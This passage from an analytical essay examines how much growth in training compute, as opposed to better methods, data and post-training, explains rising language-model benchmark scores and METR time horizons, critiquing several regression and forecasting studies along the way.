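Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and the left side is the log-odds of y. Compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. The period term represents progress shared by all developers and is the same for all models released in the same period. There are three periods of nine months to a year each, and the term is zero for the first. The developer term is a constant for each of ten major companies, such as OpenAI, Meta and Google, and for groups of other developers. It is zero for small developers. The model term is the part of the left side that the rest of the equation doesn't explain.

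The estimate of b₁ is 0.789, with a standard error of 0.192. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.789 ≈ 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 30% to about 49%.

Because all the terms are in log-odds, the researchers can convert any of them into an equivalent amount of compute. A model from the last period scores 0.692 higher in log-odds than a model from the first period with the same compute and the same kind of developer. To find how many times more compute the older model would need to catch up, they solve 0.789 × log₁₀(M) = 0.692, which gives

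M = 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877 ≈ 7.5

The paper concludes that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective. This estimate is less reliable than it seems. The term for the middle period is 0.702, so the whole gain had appeared by the first half of 2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the same calculation gives a factor of only 2.2, and its period term is not statistically significant.

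Converted in the same way, Microsoft's developer term of 1.407 means that its compute goes about 60 times as far as a small developer's, while DeepSeek's goes 2.3 times as far. Some of this advantage may come from compute that the formula misses. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of training on synthetic text, which a larger model often writes, and notes that researchers normally count only the small model's compute.

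### Why compute explains both 32% and 88%

The whole equation explains 52.6% of the variance in the log-odds. Mertens and colleagues divide this among the variables with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the variables in every possible order and averages how much each one raises R². In the four-button game, for example, size had an R² of 0.088 alone and raised R² by 0.027 when added after training method, so its Shapley share would be the average, about 0.057.

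By this method, compute explains 32% of the variance across all 809 models. Developer and period together explain about 21%, most of it due to the developer, and 47% remains unexplained. Among the major developers' models, compute explains 45%.

Yet the researchers also conclude that scale explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, meaning among the best models of their time. They base this on the top models of the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They add up the terms behind each score and calculate compute's share of the total, which is 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

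The 32% is the share of the variance in models' scores that is associated with differences in compute, so it depends on how varied the models are. If all 809 models had used the same compute, compute would explain none of the variance, even if most of each model's score came from compute. The 77% and 88% describe the makeup of a single model's score, which doesn't depend on the other models.

The share of a single score attributed to compute also depends on the level of compute chosen as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if that starting point is about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train Llama 2 70B. Starting at 10²² FLOP instead would give 52% and 81%, so the share would still rise over time.

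### From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5

The gain between two models doesn't depend on a starting point, so it is a better guide to why a newer model beats an older one. The table shows how much each term contributes, in log-odds, to the change in score for two pairs of models. The newer model in the left column raises the best score, while the one in the right column scores about the same as the older model but is the smallest from a major developer to reach 15%.

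| | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | 8 × 10²³ to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²³ to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Scaling | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, or 3.7 factors of ten, which adds 3.7 × 0.789 ≈ 2.9 to the log-odds of the score. By this estimate, scaling alone would have raised the score from 30% to 89%, higher than GPT-4.5 actually scored. The other three terms together would have lowered it from 30% to about 24%.

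That reduction comes from the model term. Mertens and colleagues read it as a sign that GPT-4.5 uses compute less efficiently than OpenAI's other models, while Llama 2 70B compares well with Meta's other models. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's size or token count, so the compute figure relies on outside estimates. GPT-4.5 scored about 0.47 below what the equation predicts, equivalent to a factor of 10^(0.47/0.789) ≈ 4 in compute. If the compute estimate were four times too high, GPT-4.5 would be as efficient as expected and scaling would contribute about 2.4 instead of 2.9.

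The scaling term also depends on which models are used to estimate the slope. When the researchers split the major developers' models at the median compute, the slope was 1.096 for the smaller half and 0.467 for the larger half. Ten times as much compute tripled the odds of a right answer among small models but multiplied them by only 1.6 among large ones. With the slope for large models, scaling would contribute 3.7 × 0.467 ≈ 1.7 to the step to GPT-4.5. In that fit, shared progress contributes 0.8 and the change of developer 0.7. Scaling would still be the largest influence, but it would make up only just over half of the positive contributions.

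The slope may be weaker among the largest models because extra compute brings smaller gains there. Errors in the compute figures could also weaken it, because the outside estimates are mostly for large models.

In the right column of the table, the newer model reached the same score with a fiftieth of the compute, although progress is usually attributed to more compute. Here, too, the compute count may be incomplete. A model with 4 billion parameters reaches 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP after about 100 billion tokens, which is very little training text for a model released in 2024 or so. If Nvidia used a larger model to teach the small one, the count leaves out most of the compute behind it. Epoch AI gives the well-documented example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger BERT model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

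Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on the hardest problems in the MATH competition set, with 785 models. Compute's share of the top model's score did not rise; it was 75% in the first period and 73% in the last. Shared progress amounted to a factor of 11, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. The unexplained differences between models were also much larger. Within the same developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 186 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th, compared with 41 times on MMLU-Pro. The researchers suggest that some developers trained specifically for mathematics, which fits the evidence that mathematical text and post-training can greatly raise mathematics scores at a fixed model size.

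### Size and tokens in one variable

Taking the logarithm of the compute formula shows what the regression assumes:

b₁ × log₁₀(6 × N × D) = b₁ × log₁₀(6) + b₁ × log₁₀(N) + b₁ × log₁₀(D)

Parameters (N) and tokens (D) share the coefficient b₁, so the regression assumes that a tenfold increase in either has the same effect. It can't be used to test whether this is true.

Gopher and Chinchilla, which used similar amounts of compute, show how misleading the assumption can be. The slope of 0.789 predicts that Chinchilla would lead by just over one point on MMLU, but it led by 7.6. A regression like this one would assign most of that lead to the period, developer or model term, and a reader would mistake it for better technique. Much of the lead came from training on more text relative to the model's size, which the claim about size and data is meant to cover.

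Compute estimates for mixture-of-experts models should count only the active parameters. Mertens and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, at 10^25.8 FLOP. DeepSeek reports that the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives 10^25.8 FLOP with the total parameter count and 10^24.5 with the active count, so the study appears to have overstated this model's compute by a factor of about 18. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek's earlier models use the active count.

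### Objections and the replies to them

Most of the 809 entries are not independent models. The researchers found token counts for 211 base models, and 770 entries on the public leaderboard they used are versions of these. They assign each fine-tuned version the compute of its base model. Because the entries are related, they provide less evidence than their number suggests, and the researchers adjust their standard errors for similarity among models from the same developer. The shared compute values also affect the 32%. Compute can't explain any difference in scores between two fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the share of variance it explains shrinks as people upload more versions. This may be why size explained more of the variance on MMLU-Pro, 69%, among the 25 models in Li's analysis, which used scores that developers had published for their own releases.

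The estimates for proprietary models come from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and the researchers accept that these estimates are very uncertain. As a check, they dropped the 16 models that rely on the site. The best remaining model of the last period is DeepSeek-V3, with 73.2%, and scaling contributes +1.5 to its lead over Llama 2 70B. Shared progress contributes +0.7, the developer −0.3 and the model −0.7. At least one of the figures must be wrong, because these four contributions add up to 1.2, while the rise from 30.2% to 73.2% is 1.8 in log-odds and the table gives a total of 2.5, the same as for GPT-4.5.

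Scaling accounts for about four fifths of the true rise of 1.8, which supports the researchers' conclusion that compute matters most. But this check includes the apparent error in DeepSeek-V3's compute. With the active parameter count and the same slope, scaling contributes only about 0.5, or just over a quarter of the rise. This correction is rough, because refitting the equation with active counts for every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. Even so, the check without outside estimates supports the conclusion much less than it seems to.

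The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because its data don't cover the computation these models use while answering. The researchers report that adding them hardly changes the division of the variance, but ten models among more than 800 couldn't have changed it much. They also report that scaling remains the largest influence at the frontier when these models are included, though its influence is smaller.

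The regression's sample ends with the last large gain that was accompanied by more training compute, so later models are a harder test of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on doing more post-training on a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. The gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was therefore slightly larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, even though training compute fell.

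Mertens and colleagues also checked whether the broad periods distort the developer terms, since some companies release most of their models late. They replaced the three periods with quarters, then with a smooth monthly trend, and also tried asymmetric versions of the log-odds curve. The results changed little. These checks do not address how developers decide how much to spend.

### Developers choose their compute

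Suppose a company finds in small experiments that a new training recipe works well, so it uses ten times as much compute to train the full model. The model scores higher because of both the recipe and the compute, but the regression has a variable only for compute. The slope therefore includes some of the recipe's benefit and is too steep. If a company with a good recipe instead uses less compute because it expects to beat its competitors anyway, the slope is too shallow.

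Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised this objection to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated how fast developers learn to do more with the same compute. In controlled experiments with a fixed recipe, the exponent linking loss to training text is about 0.37. The 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04 from models that developers had chosen to build. If selection caused the whole difference, the study would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, though Whitfill stresses that the two estimates could differ for many other reasons.

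Whitfill also simulated data in which efficiency grew by 45% a year. The regression estimated growth of 16.5% a year when better recipes tended to be used with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5), and 93% when they tended to be used with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). The exact estimates depend on how much the simulation assumes recipes vary.

The developer terms in the 809-model study solve only part of this problem. They remove any lasting advantage one company has over another, but not differences between one company's own recipes. Ho and colleagues deal with those differences by estimating the effect of compute only within families of models that share a recipe. According to Epoch AI, their method implies that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls sixfold each year, while an ordinary regression implies a twentyfold fall. Both are estimates of the same progress,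 so the share left for compute to explain depends heavily on the method.

### Epoch AI's trends on science and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (2025) plots scores against compute without terms for period or developer. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test, most models below 10²⁴ FLOP do little better than guessing. Above that, scores rise by about 12 points with each tenfold increase in compute. On the hardest MATH problems, the gain is about 17 points, but the scores are much more scattered around the trend. The table shows this scatter for seven of the models.

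| Model | Released | Training compute | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 23% |
| Qwen2 72B | June 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 39% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 21% |
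| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 45% |

Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B have nearly the same size and training compute and came out five months apart, but their scores differ by 36 points. Under the trend, that gap would require more than a hundred times the compute. Llama 3.1 70B scored 17 points higher than Llama 3 70B, as much as the trend gives for ten times the compute, although Epoch AI estimates the same compute for both.

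Qwen2 was trained on 7 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, which is the main difference between the two models. The trend predicts that the extra compute would raise the score by 7 points, but it rose by 15. Alibaba presumably also improved the text and the post-training, so the other 8 points may not come from the number of tokens.

The three Llama 3.1 models allow a comparison within one family. The 8B model scored 22%. If it took as much compute as Llama 3 8B (7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI), the slope between the 8B and 70B models is 0.79 in log-odds for each tenfold increase in compute. Between the 70B and 405B models, the slope is 0.36, which resembles the weaker slope that Mertens and colleagues found among large models. The compute figures for this family don't rely on guesses about undisclosed model sizes, but the comparison covers only one family on one test.

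Epoch AI's compute figures vary widely in quality. For open models with known token counts, Epoch AI calculates them directly from the formula. For GPT-4, the estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, a more than fivefold range. For Zhipu AI's GLM-4, the estimate depends on a speculative size of 200 billion parameters and could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate for Mistral Large starts from a report that its training cost less than 20 million euros.

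Epoch AI notes that the trends leave out many of the strongest models, such as o1, because it has no compute estimates for them. It also notes that newer models outperform older ones trained with the same compute. In an example from its later newsletter, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did far better on MMLU than GPT-3, which used about the same amount of training compute. The trends are therefore useful for describing how scores and compute rise together, but the 12 and 17 points also include the effects of everything else that improved along with compute.

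### When better methods pay off more at larger scale

Mertens and colleagues express shared progress as a single factor of 7.5, which assumes that a better method is equivalent to the same multiple of compute for small and large models. On a graph of scores against the logarithm of compute, progress then shifts the line sideways without changing its slope. If better methods help large models more, the slope also changes, and a single factor can't describe the gain.

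Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with older and newer designs. They mainly compared the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it.

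The fitted curves show why the gap widens. The part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. If the LSTM uses compute C, the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so it nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute rises tenfold. Two tenfold steps multiply it by about 3.6, close to the rise from 7.9 to 29.

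Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. They estimate that better methods since the LSTM had made compute about 3,360 times as effective by then. Two changes account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The switch to an early Transformer multiplied effective compute by 352, and rebalancing model size and training text according to the 2022 scaling law multiplied it by another 3.7. The gain from rebalancing also grows with compute at large scales. The many smaller changes they tested, such as new activation functions and optimizers, helped only a little, and equally at every scale.

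The extrapolation reaches a budget ten thousand times larger than the largest in the experiments, which used models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. Epoch AI calls an earlier version of this extrapolation heroic, and thinks better training data also explains much of the progress, because models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute.

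Economists' forecasting models often multiply compute by a single measure of efficiency and treat the product as "effective compute". According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the effect of better methods can't be inferred from the effect of more compute if efficiency grows faster at large scale. The paper cites efficiency growth of 2.5 times a year at the frontier and 1.5 times at small scale.

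It is less clear how far this undermines the 809-model study. Nearly all of its models are Transformers, so none of their progress came from the switch away from LSTMs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a 2017-style Transformer with a modern one, the exponents were almost the same (0.089 and 0.093), so adding a constant for progress is a reasonable approximation for the changes between those two designs. But they didn't run experiments on mixture of experts, better data or post-training, which developers changed a great deal between 2022 and 2025.

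Mertens and colleagues tested the assumption of a constant slope by letting the slope differ between periods. It was 0.642 in the first period, 0.128 higher in the second and 0.160 higher in the third. Neither increase was significant, and they conclude that there is no evidence of a change. However, the standard error of the 0.160 increase is 0.193, so the test could easily have missed a real one. If the slope did rise by 0.160, later methods would be equivalent to a compute multiplier about ten times as large for a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP as for one trained on 10²² FLOP.

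In that case, the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 has no unique division between scale and progress. The extra compute accounts for 3.7 × 0.642 ≈ 2.4 in log-odds at the first period's slope and about 3.0 at the last period's. The difference of 0.6 required both more compute and better methods, so crediting it to either one is arbitrary, as it was with size and data in the loss formula. Compute is still the largest contributor in this calculation at either slope, though.

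## Predicting the scores of later models

The 809-model study divided past gains between compute and progress, but a researcher with enough explanatory variables can account for almost any set of past scores. Forecasting is a harder test because the forecaster must choose an explanation before seeing the scores. If size and data account for most of the gains, a curve fitted to this year's models should also fit next year's. If newer models consistently score above the curve, something else is raising their scores.

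In 2024, David Owen of Epoch AI extrapolated curves of score against training compute to models with ten times as much compute. The forecasts were off by about 6 points on average for the combined score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks, but by about 18 points for single tasks. The larger error is the relevant one for an analogy test, which is a single task. That year, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced the scores of about 100 public models to a few underlying abilities, which rose with the logarithm of compute at a different rate in each model family. They used the weaker models to forecast the scores of stronger ones.

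### A curve for the best 2%

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what score a developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and good post-training. They collected scores on six tests for about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026, and gave each fine-tuned version the compute of its base model. For each test they then estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, as an S-shaped curve:

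q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b·z))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set where the curve climbs and how steeply. The researchers don't allow b to be negative, so the curve can't fall as compute grows.

Zhang's team fitted the curve near the top of the scores, rather than through the middle as an ordinary fit would. They multiplied each model's distance from the curve by 0.98 if it scored above the curve and by 0.02 if it scored below. One model above the curve therefore pulls on it as strongly as 49 models below, so the fitted curve has about one model in 50 above it.

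They preferred this to the best score at each level of compute because one unusual model can determine the best score. Their example is a fine-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 that its uploader named "Benchmaxx". It scored 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8%.

The table gives the curve's value for models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

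| Test | Content | Score that 2% of models exceed |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following exact instructions | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | mixed difficult tasks | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | exam questions | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest problems | competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 42.4% |

A typical model does much worse. Gemma 2 27B, with twice this compute, scored 23% on the hardest MATH problems in Epoch AI's tests.

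### Testing the curve on the next period

Zhang's team sorted the models on a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others lasting three months each. They fitted the curves to one period and checked them against the next. If a curve still held, 98% of the newer models would fall on or below it. The coverage error, which is the actual share minus 98%, stayed within 2 percentage points on four of the six tests (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR). On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on instruction following, too many newer models scored above the curve.

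The 2-point margin is a loose test for a curve that should have 98% of models below it. At most 100% of models can fall below the curve, so the error can never exceed +2 points, however far above the models the curve lies. An error of −2 points means that 4% of the newer models score above the curve, twice the intended 2%.

The study's more informative comparison is with a flat line, which predicts the same top score for every model regardless of compute. Across all six tests, the flat line's average error in coverage on the next period was 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The penalty used for fitting was also about a fifth lower for the curve. Knowing a model's compute therefore modestly improves a forecast of the best scores over this range.

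The test also covers only a short time ahead, and many of the later models are new fine-tunes of old base models. The first period includes 167 versions of Llama 3 8B, and the last includes 197. Zhang's team checked only levels of compute found in both periods, so these results can't show whether the curve would predict the score of a model larger than any before it, which is what people usually want to forecast.

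In a second check, the researchers tested about 2,400 models that weren't on the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. The old curves still lay above nearly all the best scores on every test except mathematics. This is good evidence that the top scores for a given amount of compute had not risen sharply on the other five tests. Like the coverage error, though, this check can't detect a curve that is too high.

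The result also depends on the choice of tests. On an older version of the leaderboard, which included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, top scores had stopped improving by the third period, and more compute brought little or no gain on any test except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these tests were too old or badly contaminated.

### Why mathematics kept moving

In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the top score from model size and release date, using both the leaderboard and the newer models. The table shows the score that only 2% of 13-billion-parameter models would exceed at the start and end of the period the data cover.

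| Test | Earliest models | Latest models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Size is the same in both columns, so something else produced the gains. The analysis has no variable for tokens, so more training text could explain part of them. But training a 13-billion-parameter model on 13 trillion tokens uses about 10²⁴ FLOP, and the leaderboard curve predicts a top MATH score of 54% for that much compute. The 40-point gap is rough because the two estimates come from different sets of models, but a forecast of mathematics scores from the leaderboard curve would still have been far too low.

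At the end of the data, size still affected scores on both tests, and its fitted effect on the log-odds was larger for MATH (0.76) than for MMLU-Pro (0.47). But a 13-billion-parameter model already scores near 94% on MATH, so it has little left to gain. If the formula uses the natural logarithm of size, a tenfold increase in parameters would raise the top MATH score from 94% to 99% and the top MMLU-Pro score from 52% to 76%. Zhang's team concludes that scale still limits scores on knowledge-heavy tests.

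The comparison with base models supports the same conclusion. On MMLU-Pro, base models score close to the curve for post-trained ones. On mathematics and instruction following they fall far below it, so most of what a top model can do there appears only after post-training. This supports one half of the knowledge claim, that pretraining at scale supplies knowledge, but counts against using the claim to explain mathematics scores. The division between knowledge and reasoning isn't clear-cut, though, because post-training also added little on GPQA, BIG-Bench Hard and MuSR, which all require some reasoning.

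Base models trained with more compute quite often scored lower. The top scores of post-trained models rose with compute much more consistently. A base model's score may therefore understate the ability it gained from its size and training data. On MuSR, larger base models had no clear advantage over smaller ones, but larger post-trained models did.

Contamination could also have lifted the mathematics scores. To check, the researchers compared results on AIME 2025 with results on MATH-500, a set of 500 older problems that all the models could have seen. If developers had trained on the AIME questions, models released after the February 2025 contest should have done better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 models, the later ones did slightly better than predicted, but chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. The check would miss a small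 effect, or contamination that raised both scores.

Zhang's team fitted the same kind of curve to a public leaderboard of the strongest commercial models and found a similar pattern on GPQA, where top scores rose clearly with compute. They found no such pattern on a mock version of AIME or on the hardest MATH problems, although Epoch AI had found that average scores on those problems rose with compute.

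### Compute and the length of tasks

Test scores can't rise above 100%, which makes it hard to compare their growth with that of compute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure without a ceiling. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

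METR's first paper on the measure (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, reported a doubling time of 3.6 months. The table converts these doubling times into growth per year and adds the growth in the compute of the largest training runs, which Epoch AI put at about four times a year in 2025.

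| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Time horizon, 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| Time horizon, 2025 up to August | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| Time horizon, November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| Training compute of the largest models | 6 months | 4 times |

Comparing the 4 and the 10 in the last two rows doesn't show how much of the growth compute explains, because the two quantities have different units and a doubling of compute could in principle quadruple the horizon. The acceleration is better evidence. Horizon growth rose from about 3.3 to 10 times a year, and unless the growth of training compute sped up just as much, something else changed.

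One candidate is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much compute as o1 in this stage of training, after only four months. This stage was a small part of the total budget but was growing much faster than the whole. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, though larger initial training runs still help. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, to reinforcement learning. But when METR tested models' judgment by having them design evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A growth rate for software tasks is therefore a poor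 guide to reasoning in general, and METR's tasks don't include analogies.

Developers have also changed how they use the growing supply of compute. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared models' actual sizes with the sizes that the 2022 scaling law would recommend for their compute, and found that the ratio of actual to recommended size was multiplied by 0.58 each year. If compute grows fourfold a year, the recommended size doubles, so actual size grows by only 2 × 0.58 ≈ 1.16 times, and the number of training tokens grows by 4 / 1.16 ≈ 3.4 times. This rough calculation combines trends from two different sets of models and counts only active parameters in mixture-of-experts models. It suggests that, of the two usual explanations for newer models' higher scores, more training text is now stronger than larger size.

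### How reliable the time horizons are

Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for models, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes early growth look faster than it was. It can't explain the recent acceleration, because the best models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

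The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts. The doubling time could change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

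Forecasts of the horizon have been both too high and too low. Greenblatt thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by August 2025, but progress that year came without any very large jumps. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But in November, METR estimated up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks, so the January forecast may turn out to be close.

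Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such trends exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam extrapolated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 from Epoch AI's capability index. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes for work inside the company. The two figures measure different things, since METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work inside a company is messier. The gap is a reason to be wary of applying a forecast for one kind of task to another.

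### If compute grows more slowly

Shortages of power, money or chips may eventually limit the growth of training compute. Whether progress would then slow depends on how much of the rise in scores that growth has caused.

The best case that it would slow comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Efficiency improves through experiments, and experiments also need compute. After enough time, efficiency therefore grows at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute, so

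growth of horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + r × growth of experimental compute)

where growth is measured on a logarithmic scale, γ is the return to effective compute, and r is how much efficiency developers get from experiments. If both kinds of compute grow half as fast, so does the horizon.

OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew about 3.3 times a year, and the researchers estimate that efficiency improved about 3.5 times a year. An ordinary decomposition would attribute about half the growth in horizons to compute and half to better methods, but in the researchers' model the improvement in methods also depends on compute. If compute's growth rate halved on a log scale, from 3.3 to 1.8 times a year, horizons would therefore double every 14 months instead of every 7.

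The three researchers tested the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models differ in compute but share their methods. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and one slope fitted every combination of family and test (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after allowing for imbalances between model size and training text). A plausible explanation is that when one mistake spoils a task, halving the error rate per step doubles the horizon (the length of task that a model completes half the time). The falling error rate in Krajewski and colleagues' formula would then make the horizon rise as a power of compute.

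The model predicts 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033 if spending follows OpenAI's own projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Simple extrapolation gave 2029. For 80% success, the model's date is seven years later than the extrapolated one.

The weakest part of the argument is its evidence over time. Compute and the horizon both grew exponentially between 2019 and 2025, but so did other things, so their growth alone can't show that one caused the other. This is collinearity again, with time as the shared influence. The comparison within families avoids this problem, but it tests only whether training compute affects the horizon, not whether better methods also depend on compute. Horizon growth of 10 times a year is also hard to fit into the model, because compute for research and training would need to have grown about tenfold a year too, or the return to compute would need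 to have risen.

The strongest opposing argument is that research effort can replace compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour to the equation for efficiency. If labour and experimental compute count equally, and labour keeps growing at the rate compute used to grow while compute growth halves, the figures above imply that the horizon would double about every 11 months instead of 14. Labour could grow much faster than that if AI systems do the research.

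Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, work out when this would be enough to speed up progress with compute held fixed. Each 1% improvement in efficiency would have to raise the rate of further improvements by more than 1%, counting both the effect of existing ideas on new ones and the help from more capable AI. In their calibration, this happens if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which is below the threshold but rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) would be the most direct evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered most informative.

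Developers could also use more compute for inference. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about 1.6 million tokens to reach 70% on GPQA's hardest questions, while the larger models needed 111,000. That is 14 times as many tokens, though the post gives the increase as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times. Longer answers stop raising scores beyond a certain point, and models with more training compute score higher at every length. Ord's estimate suggests that reinforcement learning also takes a lot of compute.

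METR's November 2026 estimate does not yet show a slowdown that was predicted for about that time. In 2025, Epoch AI argued that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would match the largest training budgets within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as those budgets, and progress might slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, similarly predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Developers don't publish their reinforcement learning compute, so outsiders can't tell whether it has reached that point. Epoch AI also allowed that better data or algorithms might have caused most of the gains, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slows.

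Compute and methods have improved together for years, which makes it hard to tell how much each one affects scores. If compute levelled off while spending on research continued, their effects would be easier to separate.
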